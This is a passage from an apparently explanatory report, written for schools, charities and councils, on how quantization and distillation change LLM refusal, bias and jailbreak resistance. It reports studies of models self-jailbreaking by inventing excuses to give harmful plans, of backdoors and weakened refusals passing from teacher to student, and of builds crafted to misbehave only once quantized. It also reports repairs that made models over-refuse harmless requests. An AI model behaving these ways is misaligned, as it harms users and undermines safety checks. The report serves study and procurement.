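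The falls in refusal rates are consistent with a test of 220 requests per build. If that was the test's size, a change of 2.7 points is six requests. Two AI judges agreed on 89.9% of 11,470 replies, and switching judges did not change which builds counted as dangerous. But Kadadekar had no human labels to check the judges against, and the tests included no prompts in languages other than English.

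*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) reports much more reassuring results. Prasad and Pal tested nine models at full precision, in 8-bit GPTQ and in 4-bit AWQ. They collected about 322,000 replies, roughly 2,000 for each combination of settings, and used six AI models to judge them. For seven of the nine models, the 4-bit build had the same attack success rate as the original or a lower one. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safeguards to begin with. Its attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

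AWQ therefore looks dangerous in one audit and mostly harmless in the other. The strength of the original model's safeguards may explain part of the difference. Kaya cites work by Razan and Shivam in which 4-bit rounding mainly broke refusals that were already close to compliance, and a weakly protected model probably has more of those. Kaya also cites an audit in which Kharinaev and colleagues tested 66 quantized variants and found no method that was consistently the safest.

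### The same prompt can get different answers

Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At zero, the model always picks the most likely next token, and at higher settings it sometimes picks others. In Prasad and Pal's tests, temperature caused more safety problems than quantization. At a temperature of 1.0, vulnerable models flipped their decisions to refuse or comply at rates of up to 53.0%, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly. Quantization and high temperature did not systematically worsen each other's effects.

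*The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested four models on 876 prompts and found the same kind of instability. For Llama 3.1 8B, the flip rate rose from 5.1% at a temperature of zero to 23.6% at 1.0. But a lower temperature isn't always safer. In an example from *Q-resafe* (2025), a paper on repairing quantized models, lowering a Llama 2 model's temperature from 0.9 to 0.7 was enough to get past its safeguards.

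A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, which makes it harder to compare a quantized build with its original. A school might ask its homework tutor for something obscene, get a refusal and record a pass, but a pupil might then get a different answer to the same words. If the school next tries a quantized build and it complies, quantization may not be the cause.

Kaya found that single answers are an unreliable guide to whether quantization affects safety, even at a temperature of zero. 8-bit copies of three models were almost indistinguishable from the originals on ordinary text, yet 65% to 93% of their replies to harmful requests were worded differently. An AI judge changed its verdict on 3% to 10% of the requests, but these changes nearly cancelled out, and the overall rate of harmful replies moved by no more than 1.2 percentage points. Kaya therefore used the 8-bit copies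 as a control and counted only changes in the overall rate as effects of quantization.

### Is it the size of the rounding error or its pattern?

Kaya then tried to explain why audits disagree. Rounding to four bits changes all of a model's weights slightly. Any change of that size might push a given model in the same direction, towards either more refusals or fewer, and audits would then disagree because they test different models. Or the direction might depend on the particular pattern of rounding errors, so that two builds of the same model could behave differently.

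Kaya ran two tests on the three models, which had three to four billion parameters each. The first gave the models 562 harmful requests and forced each reply to begin with eight tokens of compliance, to see whether the model would continue to comply. The second gave them 400 jailbreak prompts without forcing how the replies began.

Two of the three models changed, in opposite directions. With a forced start, 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content in 24.2% of replies, up from 18.0% for the original. On the jailbreak prompts, 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B did what the user asked 34.8% of the time, down from 45.0% for the original. Qwen3-4B showed no clear change in either test.

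The Llama build also refused more harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks (15.2%, against the original's 9.5%), so its lower figure doesn't mean it was better at recognising harm. For a charity whose clients describe violence and smuggling in plain terms, such refusals could be a nuisance or worse.

Kaya made altered versions of both models to separate the effect of the rounding errors' size from the effect of their pattern. One version reversed the sign of each error. In the five-weight example, 0.31 would become 0.32 instead of 0.30, and −0.46 would become −0.42 instead of −0.50. In three versions Kaya shuffled the errors within each group of weights, and in another three replaced them with random noise of the same overall size. Two more versions kept the real errors but scaled them, one to half their size and the other to twice their size.

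The table gives the change from the original in percentage points. A positive number means more harmful replies or more jailbreaks fulfilled.

| Disturbance to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding errors | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Same errors, opposite sign | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Six shuffled or random versions, average | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Six shuffled or random versions, range | −2.5 to +2.7 | −7.3 to +6.5 |
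| Real errors at half size | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Real errors at twice the size | +10.7 | −17.8 |

Kaya concludes that each change depends on the particular rounding errors in the build. The shuffled and random versions had an average effect close to zero. If the size of the errors alone determined the direction of the change, these versions should have moved each model the same way as the real build. Reversing the real errors reversed the estimated effect, and enlarging them enlarged it.

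The evidence is less clear for Llama than for Qwen. Llama's three shuffled versions reduced compliance by an average of 4.8 points, almost half the effect of the real 4-bit build, so general sensitivity to disturbance may explain part of the change. For both models, the version with reversed errors differed clearly from the real build but not from the original.

Results from other 4-bit formats also suggest that the pattern of the errors matters more than their size. AWQ raised Qwen2.5-3B's compliance after a forced start by 4.8 points but had no clear effect on Llama-3.2-3B's response to jailbreaks. Q4_K_M had no clear effect on either. MXFP4 did the most damage to all three models' predictions of ordinary text, yet left Qwen's forced-start result unchanged. The half-size errors hardly affected Llama's predictions of ordinary text, so a routine quality check would probably have missed them,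 but they still reduced its compliance with jailbreaks by 5.8 points.

Kaya's explanation would explain why the two studies disagree about Llama-3.2-3B. In Kadadekar's audit, the GPTQ build's refusal rate on harmful requests was 21 points lower than the original model's. In Kaya's study, a GPTQ build of the same model fulfilled jailbreak requests at a rate 5 points lower than the original. The two builds contain different rounding errors, but the tests also used different prompts, which may account for part of the disagreement. Kaya's study also can't explain why some of the changes in Kadadekar's audit are much larger than its own.

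### Errors by the judges

The measured size of these effects depends on who or what decides whether a reply is harmful. For Qwen2.5-3B, Kaya found an increase of 6.2 points using an AI judge and 19.4 points using human labels, with a margin of 6 to 33 for the human-labelled figure. Kaya was the only person who labelled the replies. The AI judge missed many replies that had started to comply before the 128-token limit cut them off.

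Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, looked for measurement errors in tests of eight models with fewer than two billion parameters. Each model answered 520 harmful requests at 16, 8 and 4 bits. A common way to count refusals is to search the start of each reply for stock phrases, but one family of models wrote its refusals with a curly apostrophe that the listed phrases lacked, and other replies refused only after a long preamble. In a sample of 90 replies labelled by two people, the search found a third of the refusals. The researchers had deliberately included some of these hard cases, and without them the search found 60%.

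With a corrected search, refusals at 4 bits fell by 4.7 points on average. Abbas and colleagues used the human labels to estimate what those 4.7 points consisted of:

- 2.6 points were harmful replies.
- 1.0 point was replies that neither refused nor did harm.
- 1.1 points were refusals that the search had missed.

Even the 2.6-point increase is uncertain. The two annotators often disagreed, and the estimate assumes that the automated labels are equally reliable for quantized and original replies. If quantized replies were actually harmful 2.6 points less often than original replies with the same automated label, there would be no increase.

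The models also varied widely around the average. At 4 bits, SmolLM2-1.7B failed to refuse harmful requests 18.5 percentage points more often, while four of the eight models showed no clear change. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B.

The choice of scoring method can reverse a result. In one test, models must pick a correct answer over an invented one, which is the kind of accuracy a town council needs. The 4-bit build of SmolLM2-1.7B scored 9.8 points higher than the original under one standard scoring method and 13.6 points lower under another, so a vendor could truthfully quote either figure.

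### Stereotypes below three bits

Refusal tests don't measure how a model handles stereotypes. Suppose a pupil asks an AI homework tutor to finish an essay that opens with the claim that parents of a certain religion neglect their children. A good tutor would correct the claim or decline to build on it. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) calls such a reply a rebuttal and measures how often quantized models still give one.

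The models were Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B, both much larger than those in the other audits, and Bonsai-27B, which its developer trained from Qwen3.6-27B to work at one bit per weight. In the main test, each build answered 160 article openings containing a stereotype, five times each. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled the answers, with Gemini as a second judge.

Ferrara also measured how many bits per weight each build uses. A build's label can understate this number because software often keeps some parts of a model at higher precision. The "3-bit" builds of Qwen and Gemma store 4.31 and 4.01 bits per weight, so a study that relied on labels would have attributed its safety results to the wrong level of compression.

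The table compares each build with its full-precision original, using Claude's labels.

| Build | Measured bits per weight | Change in rebuttals | Change in answers endorsing the stereotype | Answers that only repeated the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, "4-bit" | 5.24 | +1.4 points | +1.2 points | Under 1% |
| Qwen, "3-bit" | 4.31 | 0.0 points | +1.4 points | Under 1% |
| Gemma, "3-bit" | 4.01 | +4.4 points | −1.5 points | Under 1% |
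| Qwen, "2-bit" | 2.79 | −24.8 points | −0.1 points | 26% |
| Qwen, "1.75-bit" | 2.27 | −53.7 points | +0.3 points | 53% |
| Gemma, "2-bit" | 2.22 | −27.6 points | +16.9 points | 6% at most |
| Bonsai, trained at one bit | 1.13 | −28.4 points | +20.4 points | 6% at most |

Rebuttals barely changed at 4.0 bits and above, but fell by 25 to 54 points in every build at 2.8 bits and below. The two Qwen builds often just repeated the opening, which a teacher would notice quickly. Gemma and Bonsai kept writing, and more of what they wrote supported the stereotype.

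A refusal test could easily miss the problem. Bonsai still refused 98.8% of openly harmful requests. The 2.79-bit Qwen build passed Ferrara's checks on refusals, over-refusal and multiple-choice bias, even though a quarter of its answers to the article openings were useless.

The two judges, Claude and Gemini, sometimes disagreed. For the 2.22-bit Gemma build, Claude measured a 27.6-point drop in rebuttals and a 16.9-point rise in endorsements, while Gemini measured 9.8 and 5.0 points. Both judges also counted too many answers as rebuttals. In a human check of 80 answers, one annotator's labels implied a rebuttal rate of 47%, against 76% for Claude and 63% for Gemini. This overcounting can't create a difference between a build and its original if it is equally common at every precision, but 80 answers are too few to confirm that it is. When Ferrara counted only the rebuttals that both judges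 recognised, rebuttals still fell by 12.5 to 44.4 points in builds below three bits.

Ferrara tested nothing between 2.79 and 4.01 bits, so behaviour could break down anywhere in that range. Rath and Maliakkal (2026) offer some evidence from smaller models in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*. According to Ferrara, they found that 3-bit quantization made 6% to 21% of previously unbiased multiple-choice answers stereotypical.

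Whether a model reasons before answering sometimes matters more than the number of bits. On a second set of prompts, in eight languages, Qwen endorsed stereotypes 9.5 to 15.1 points less often with reasoning switched on, while Gemma improved by at most 1.8 points. A school that runs Qwen at four bits might therefore gain more from switching on reasoning, even though each answer takes longer, than from paying for the memory to run the original model.

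### Korean and Arabic

Quantization can reduce safety more in other languages than in English. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) tested three models from 2024, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on harmful requests in English, Korean and Arabic. The table gives the share of safe replies.

| Model | Language | Original | 4-bit GPTQ | 4-bit AWQ |
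|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | English | 92.9% | 93.4% | 93.7% |
| Gemma-7B | Korean | 50.9% | 43.9% | 45.3% |
| Gemma-7B | Arabic | 57.1% | 55.8% | 56.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 83.3% | 78.7% | 80.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Korean | 15.2% | 6.9% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arabic | 31.9% | 15.3% | 24.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | English | 87.1% | 87.0% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Korean | 81.3% | 74.5% | 80.2% |
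| Qwen-2.5-7B | Arabic | 81.4% | 72.3% | 77.6% |

In Korean and Arabic, every 4-bit build gave fewer safe replies than its original. In English, four of the six gave slightly more safe replies or almost the same number. A charity that compared a build with its original only in English could therefore miss a drop in safe replies to clients who use Korean or Arabic.

An AI model labelled all the replies and put unrelated or garbled ones in a separate category, so some of the missing safe replies may have been nonsense. The GPTQ build of Llama, which lost the most in Arabic, also fell from 76.5% to 34.7% accuracy on an English multiple-choice test about safety, so a basic quality check would probably have caught the damage.

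The choice of model matters far more here than the choice of format. Even the worse of Qwen's two 4-bit builds gave safe replies to 72.3% of the Arabic requests, more than twice the share for Llama at full precision. A charity using a 4-bit Llama would have gained more safety on these requests by switching to either 4-bit Qwen build than by paying for the extra memory to run the original Llama.

Al Hakim and colleagues also tested three 8-bit methods. Two stayed within four points of the originals in all three languages. The third, SmoothQuant, did nearly as well on Llama and Qwen but made Gemma-7B produce only irrelevant or invalid replies, which anyone who tried that build would notice immediately.

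### Can the damage be repaired?

Al Hakim and colleagues propose a repair called Critical Weight Protection, which leaves the most important weights unrounded. They first estimate how sensitive a model's behaviour is to each weight, using the average squared gradient. The gradient measures how quickly the model's error on a set of examples changes as the weight changes. Each weight then gets a safety score:

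safety score = sensitivity on harmful requests − β × sensitivity on ordinary requests

The number β, which the researchers set to 1, controls how much the second term counts. A weight with a high score matters more for safety than for general ability. The researchers calculate a similar score for fairness and add the two. They keep the 60% of weights with the highest totals at 16 bits and round the rest to four bits.

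With this protection, the AWQ build of Llama-3.1-8B gave safe replies to 66.1% of the Korean requests and 89.1% of the Arabic ones, up from 9.6% and 24.7%. The original model's figures were 15.2% and 31.9%, so the protected build was much more cautious than the original. Such a build should also be tested on harmless requests, in case it has started to refuse those too.

The repair loses most of the memory saving. It keeps 60% of the weights at 16 bits and the rest at 4 bits, an average of 11.2 bits per weight, so a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 38 GB. An ordinary 8-bit build would need about 29 GB and usually stays close to the original. Protecting only 20% of the weights would reduce the average to 6.4 bits. In English tests on Llama, that version fulfilled fewer harmful requests than the original (4.8% against 6.1%), but its accuracy on the multiple-choice safety test fell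 by 2.7 points.

Other repairs change the weights after rounding. *Q-resafe* identifies the weights that matter most for safety and adjusts them with further training. In *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, Le proposes moving the quantized weights back towards patterns associated with safe behaviour. Al Hakim and colleagues compared their way of choosing weights with the one in *Q-resafe*, and each method did better on one of two tests of harmful requests. A small charity is unlikely to make these repairs itself, but it could look for a build whose maker has made them and published results for both harmful and harmless requests.

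### What a buyer can infer from the number of bits

A buyer can usually expect an 8-bit version of a model to be about as safe as the original. Kaya found no clear change at 8 bits in any of three models, and none of Kadadekar's 8-bit versions changed its refusals by more than 2.6 points. Abbas and colleagues tested eight models and found a clear change at 8 bits in one, which refused more often. An eight-billion-parameter model needs about 8.5 GB at 8 bits, compared with 16 GB for the original and 4.5 GB for a typical 4-bit version. If a charity's computer has the extra 4 GB, the charity has little reason to accept the greater uncertainty at 4 bits.

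The original model's safety results are a useful starting point for a 4-bit build, but they can't replace a test of the build itself. Q4_K_M has the best record of the 4-bit formats in these studies, but that record comes from tests of a few small models with English prompts. The buyer should know the exact build, because another with the same number of bits may behave differently. The buyer should also know who made it, since, as Kaya notes, a third party can craft a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only once someone quantizes it. A useful test would give the build and the original the same prompts, in the languages that clients or pupils use, with enough prompts to tell a real change from chance.

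Buyers of hosted access may find this hard, because a provider might not say how it has quantized the weights, or whether it also quantizes the model's working memory, called the KV cache. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, reports that quantizing this memory can weaken refusals too.

Many buyers also face a choice between a larger model that is heavily quantized and a smaller one that is lightly quantized. For example, about 15 GB of memory can hold a 27-billion-parameter model at 4.5 bits per parameter or a 14-billion-parameter model at 8.5. The larger model may be more capable and safer to begin with, even if quantization does it more harm. The audits compare each build with its own original, so they don't show which of the two would be safer, and the buyer would have to try both.

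A buyer should treat a build under 3 bits as a different model whose safety nobody has yet established. The evidence on large models comes from only four builds, including one that its developer trained at one bit, but all four gave many fewer rebuttals to prejudiced statements. Passing a refusal test is weak evidence that such a build will correct a pupil's prejudice rather than elaborate on it. If a model fits on the school's computer only when compressed below 3 bits, the school should first try a smaller model at 4 or 8 bits.

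## Does distillation make a model less safe?

If a school chooses a small model because it fits on its computer, that model may well be distilled. In several studies, distillation made models more willing to fulfil harmful requests, even when the training material contained nothing harmful. But the effect varies widely in size, and ordinary extra training can do similar damage. A developer can often repair much of the damage with a small amount of safety training, but a buyer can't tell from the label "distilled" whether the developer has done so.

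### Two ways to copy a teacher

One way to distil a model is to match the teacher's probabilities. Before a language model writes each token, it gives every possible next token a probability, and training can move the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, used this formula:

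loss = (1 − α) × ordinary training loss + α × divergence from the teacher

The ordinary training loss is high when the student gives a low probability to the word that comes next in the training text. The divergence is zero when the student's and teacher's predictions are identical, and grows as they differ more. The number α, which the researchers set to 0.5, controls how much the teacher influences the student's training.

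Suppose the training text says that the library opens at nine, and the models give these probabilities to the last word:

| Next word | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| nine | 70% | 50% |
| ten | 20% | 30% |
| noon | 10% | 20% |

- Ordinary training loss: −ln 0.5 = 0.69
- Divergence: 0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.2) = 0.09
- Total loss: 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.39

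Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this total over a large amount of text.

The other way is to have the teacher write replies and train the student on them like any other text. This doesn't require the teacher's probabilities, so it works even when the teacher is a closed model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used this method to make six smaller models from its reasoning model R1, by training existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families also use distillation to improve their smaller models.

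### Harmless examples, weaker refusals

The student model has often already had safety training, and its refusals depend on the same weights as its other behaviour. If thousands of new examples all show a question followed by a helpful answer, training pushes those weights towards answering, and no example pushes them back towards refusing.

Budathoki and colleagues measured the effect on three small models. Each learned from a larger model in its own family, using about 11,400 ordinary instructions, such as a question about which percussion instruments are easy to learn. One version of the training used text in chat format, with special markers that show where the user's turn and the model's turn begin. The other used the same text without the markers. The researchers then tested every model in chat format, as most products would use it. The table gives attack success rates on two sets of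 harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench.

| Student | Test | Before distillation | Distilled in plain format | Distilled in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% |
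| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% |

Distillation in chat format made all three students less safe on both tests, but the student whose safety fell most was different on each test. A buyer who saw only the SORRY-Bench results would think Llama had hardly changed.

The teacher model may cause little of the loss in safety. When the researchers trained the same students on the same instructions in chat format without a teacher, Gemma's attack success rate on SORRY-Bench rose to 53.2% and Qwen's on HarmBench to 31.9%, both slightly higher than with distillation. Only Llama was much less safe with a teacher, with an attack success rate on HarmBench of 39.8%, against 22.5% without one. A vendor that trains a safe model further on its own lesson plans could therefore reduce its safety just as much, and would have no reason to describe the model as distilled.

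Developers also have a reason to use the chat format. It raised Gemma's score for similarity to reference answers from 22.4 to 30.2, while the plain format raised it only to 23.6.

### Is the student's format to blame?

Budathoki and colleagues gave the teacher and the student different formats and concluded that the student's format is the main cause of the damage.

| Teacher's format | Student's format | Llama, HarmBench | Gemma, SORRY-Bench |
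|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | No distillation | 12.2% | 16.0% |
| Plain | Plain | 29.8% | 19.2% |
| Chat | Plain | 11.4% | 16.9% |
| Plain | Chat | 13.4% | 18.3% |
| Chat | Chat | 39.8% | 51.4% |

These results don't support the conclusion well. If the student's format were the main cause, chat-format students should do badly whatever the teacher's format. But with a plain-format teacher, both chat-format students stayed within 2.3 points of their original scores. The large increases appeared only when the formats matched, and for Llama even matching plain formats did far more damage than mismatched ones. Students with mismatched formats may also have learned less from their teachers, but the comparison doesn't include usefulness scores to check this.

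The teacher models may have been more vulnerable to attack in chat format. One of the paper's tables describes them as fine-tuned, and when the researchers fine-tuned the larger Gemma model in chat format, its attack success rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 12.1% to 46.4%. If they used a teacher like that, the student model could have learned the same vulnerability from it.

There is stronger evidence that distillation is riskier when both models use the chat format than when both use the plain format. The difference remained when the researchers measured divergence in other ways, and it also appeared in the models' internal activity. For each model, they calculated a refusal direction, which is the average difference between its internal activity on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. On a scale where 1 means distillation left this direction unchanged, the similarity was 0.97 to 0.99 with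 the plain format but only 0.53 to 0.75 with the chat format.

All three student models had only two or three billion parameters, and the researchers trained them with LoRA, which saves computation by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Larger models, or models whose developers retrain every weight, may change by different amounts.

### Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

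Early evidence about larger models came from DeepSeek's releases. *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, February 2025) compared the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 with the version that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The share of safe responses fell from 70.4% to 43.2% on tasks that involved running code, from 52.9% to 46.0% on a broad set of policy violations, and from 27.1% to 22.3% on help with cyberattacks. The distilled model did 11 points better in one policy category, hate and toxicity.

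In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested all six distilled models in Chinese and found mixed results. Four became worse at identifying risky content in multiple-choice questions, by up to 9.8 points, while two improved. The share of harmful replies to risky questions fell in four models and rose slightly in the other two. The researchers suggest that some of the distilled models benefited from the Chinese text in DeepSeek's training data.

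*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2026) found far larger safety losses in English. Yong and Bach gave 313 harmful requests to a range of open-weight models before and after training on reasoning, mostly in maths, science or code. Attack success rates rose from under 5% to between 60% and 95%. These figures include some fairly mild failures, because any answer above the lowest of five harmfulness levels counted as a possible success.

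The models usually still recognised the requests as harmful. When asked whether the requests were safe, three of the models classified 95% to 99% of them correctly. But in their written reasoning, the models often invented an excuse to answer. Asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model supposed the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, then gave a plan. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. It accounted for 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, depending on the model. Self-jailbreaking also appeared in models that had learned to reason through trial and error without a teacher's text, which suggests reasoning training can weaken refusals with or without distillation.

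The evidence on newer models is mixed. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2026) tested three R1-distilled models and Qwen3-14B, which belongs to a newer family that uses distillation. On 50 openly harmful questions, the R1-distilled models each gave unsafe replies to between 18 and 30, and Qwen3-14B to only two. But when another AI model repeatedly rewrote the questions to get past refusals, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe replies to 46, more than any of the R1-distilled models. A town council that saw only the first result might wrongly conclude that the newer model was safe.

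Results for Google's Gemma models don't follow a simple trend either. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), attacks succeeded about 19% of the time against Gemma 2, 33% to 35% against Gemma 3 and 8% to 15% against Gemma 4. The models differed in size, and the study didn't compare them before and after distillation, so the results don't show how much distillation contributed.

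*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) used 10,000 examples distilled from DeepSeek. A keyword search flagged only 146 of them, nearly all for the word "ricin" in chemistry or science problems. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (November 2026) reports a broad loss of safety after reasoning training, but cautions that its comparison across model families does not establish a universal cause.

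### Copying a teacher's refusals

Distilling refusals into a model can make it less safe, according to *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained three smaller models on OpenAI o1-mini's replies to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages. They then tested the three models on 3,150 other prompts, some in languages missing from the training data.

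| Model | Jailbreaks that succeeded before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| o1-mini (the teacher) | 3.1% | – |

Llama's increase was too small to be statistically significant, but Gemma's was large and appeared in repeated runs. All three models also scored 4.6 to 7.8 points lower on school-level maths problems.

The way the teacher refuses may explain much of this. An AI judge labelled about a third of the teacher's replies "boundary" cases, such as a careful answer about a controversial historical event or an attempt to keep an unsafe role-play harmless. A small student may learn from these to engage with a dangerous topic without learning where the teacher stops. When the researchers removed these replies, the damage shrank or even reversed, but reasoning scores still fell.

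Zhang, Loye and colleagues found a similar problem with R1's safe replies. Sometimes R1 rejected a request for bomb-making instructions, but its reply showed hesitation over whether to play the character in the jailbreak prompt. An automated safety filter let these examples through because they weren't harmful in themselves. In a test with one student model, removing them along with the other risky examples reduced the attack success rate from 45% to 21%, while removing only the other risky examples did not reduce it.

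The training method also affects how safe the student is. A developer can have the student write its own replies and the teacher score them token by token. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), this method passed on more of a safe teacher's resistance to attacks than training on the teacher's text did. Training on the teacher's text could leave the student less resistant than ordinary safety training would have.

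A distilled model that has learned to reason about safety may still do so inconsistently. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports that when distilled models were given eight attempts at a request they had first answered unsafely, they often answered safely in more than half of them. A single safe answer is therefore weak evidence that the next will be safe, as with quantized models.

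### Can hidden traits pass to the student?

A student model can pick up traits that don't appear in the text it trains on, an effect called subliminal learning. In the original experiment, described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers sometimes developed the same obsession.

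A love of cats is harmless, but willingness to answer dangerous questions isn't. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened two teachers' refusals by altering their internal activity, and had them answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts. They trained students on the answers and calculated how much of the teacher's decline each student had absorbed:

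transfer ratio = rise in the student's attack success rate ÷ rise in the teacher's

With the strongest alteration, the share of harmful requests that the Qwen2.5 teacher fulfilled rose from 4% to 92%. Its student fulfilled 60%, compared with 6% for a student of the unaltered teacher. The student's increase of 54 percentage points was 0.61 times the teacher's increase of 88. For Llama-2, the ratio was 0.32. Llama-2 students were almost unaffected until their teacher was badly compromised. When the teacher fulfilled 45% of harmful requests, the student fulfilled 5%. Each percentage comes from only 100 prompts.

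Each student in this experiment had the same base model as its teacher, which may be necessary for the effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that preferences for animals did not pass between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. The LoRA paper argues that the effect comes from LoRA itself. If so, the effect may matter less for developers who retrain all of a model's weights. König and colleagues used a form of LoRA, so their experiment can't settle the question.

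The method of distillation also affects which behaviours a student model inherits. Mansurov and colleagues built teacher models with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. The trigger made the teachers refuse at least 99% of requests. Students trained on the teachers' text almost never inherited the backdoor, refusing 0% to 3% of the time, while students trained to match the teachers' probabilities on ordinary instructions refused 19% to 85.5% of the time. However, *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that backdoors can pass through unrelated data when the models share a base model, so training on text alone may not reliably keep them out.

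Inflated test scores pass from a teacher model to its student model more easily than backdoors do. When Mansurov and colleagues trained a teacher model on questions from a science benchmark, its student's score rose from 29.3% to 35.9%, even though the student never trained on those questions. A distilled model's high capability score may therefore overstate how well it would do a school's or charity's own work.

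### How much can safety training repair?

Developers can restore many of the lost refusals with a few extra training examples. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety to 1,000 science and maths examples, and the resulting model refused more than 95% of harmful requests without losing reasoning ability. In about 37% of its safe replies, it still made excuses for the harmful request before refusing.

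Zhang, Loye and colleagues trained the models on 1,000 safety examples and 100 harmless ones. They prompted R1 to write refusals that were firm from the start, which avoided the hesitation that had spoiled its ordinary replies. The table shows each model's results before and after this training. Attack success is an average over plain questions and two kinds of jailbreak.

| Model | Attack success | Reasoning score | Harmless requests refused |
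|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 63.3% → 6.7% | 58.4 → 58.9 | 0.8% → 6.7% |
| R1-distilled Llama, 8B | 60.0% → 6.0% | 47.2 → 41.9 | 2.6% → 5.3% |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 32B | 52.0% → 3.3% | 73.5 → 73.4 | 2.0% → 7.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.0% → 6.7% | 80.0 → 76.6 | 2.7% → 10.7% |

The repair greatly reduced attack success in every model, but two of the four scored several points lower on reasoning, and all four refused more harmless requests. The measured refusal rates may be too low, because the 100 harmless training examples came from the same collection as the test questions. When trained without those examples, one model refused up to 54.7% of harmless requests.

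Another test found a much larger drawback. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), two repairs raised the share of harmless requests that an R1-distilled model refused from 1.6% to 36.4% and 41.2%. One repair used STAR-1, the collection from which Yong and Bach took their 50 examples. Both repaired models refused every openly harmful request, but refused less reliably when they had to piece together a harmful goal from fragments of a long document. For a refugee charity, whose caseworkers often ask about violence and false papers, the added safety might not be worth the extra refusals.

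The source of the safety examples can affect how much reasoning ability a model loses in safety training. *ThinkSafe* (2026) found that training on examples from another model family consistently reduced reasoning performance, even when it improved safety. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), a model learned from a copy of itself that was given extra safety instructions. This gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than learning from another model, especially for the smallest models trained.

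### What the label "distilled" leaves out

A name such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B identifies the teacher (R1) and the model that DeepSeek retrained (Llama), but a buyer can't rely on either model's safety results. R1 is a different model, and Llama's results are from before the retraining, which may have made it less safe.

A buyer also can't tell from the word "distilled" whether the developer matched the teacher's probabilities or trained on its text, which examples it chose, or whether it added safety training afterwards. That safety training can make two models with the same teacher and the same base differ greatly. China Unicom, the company behind the Chinese study, used about 50,000 examples to give safety training to all six of DeepSeek's distilled models and R1 itself, and published the results as separate models with "Safe" in their names. A charity that downloads one of the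 originals by mistake gets a model without this added training.

The absence of a "distilled" label is even less informative, because leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. Some of the cheap models that refuse harmful requests about as often as the same developer's expensive ones may therefore be distilled too. Anthropic also warns that models distilled without permission from the original model's owner lack necessary safeguards, but it has a commercial interest in discouraging such copying. A distilled model's safety depends on how its developer trained it, whether or not the developer had permission.

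A buyer should ask the vendor which safety tests it ran after the model's last round of training. If the vendor can show results only for the teacher model or for the student model before distillation, nobody may have tested the model that pupils or clients will use. The buyer should also ask how often the model refuses harmless requests.

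## How does the way a model is served change its safety?

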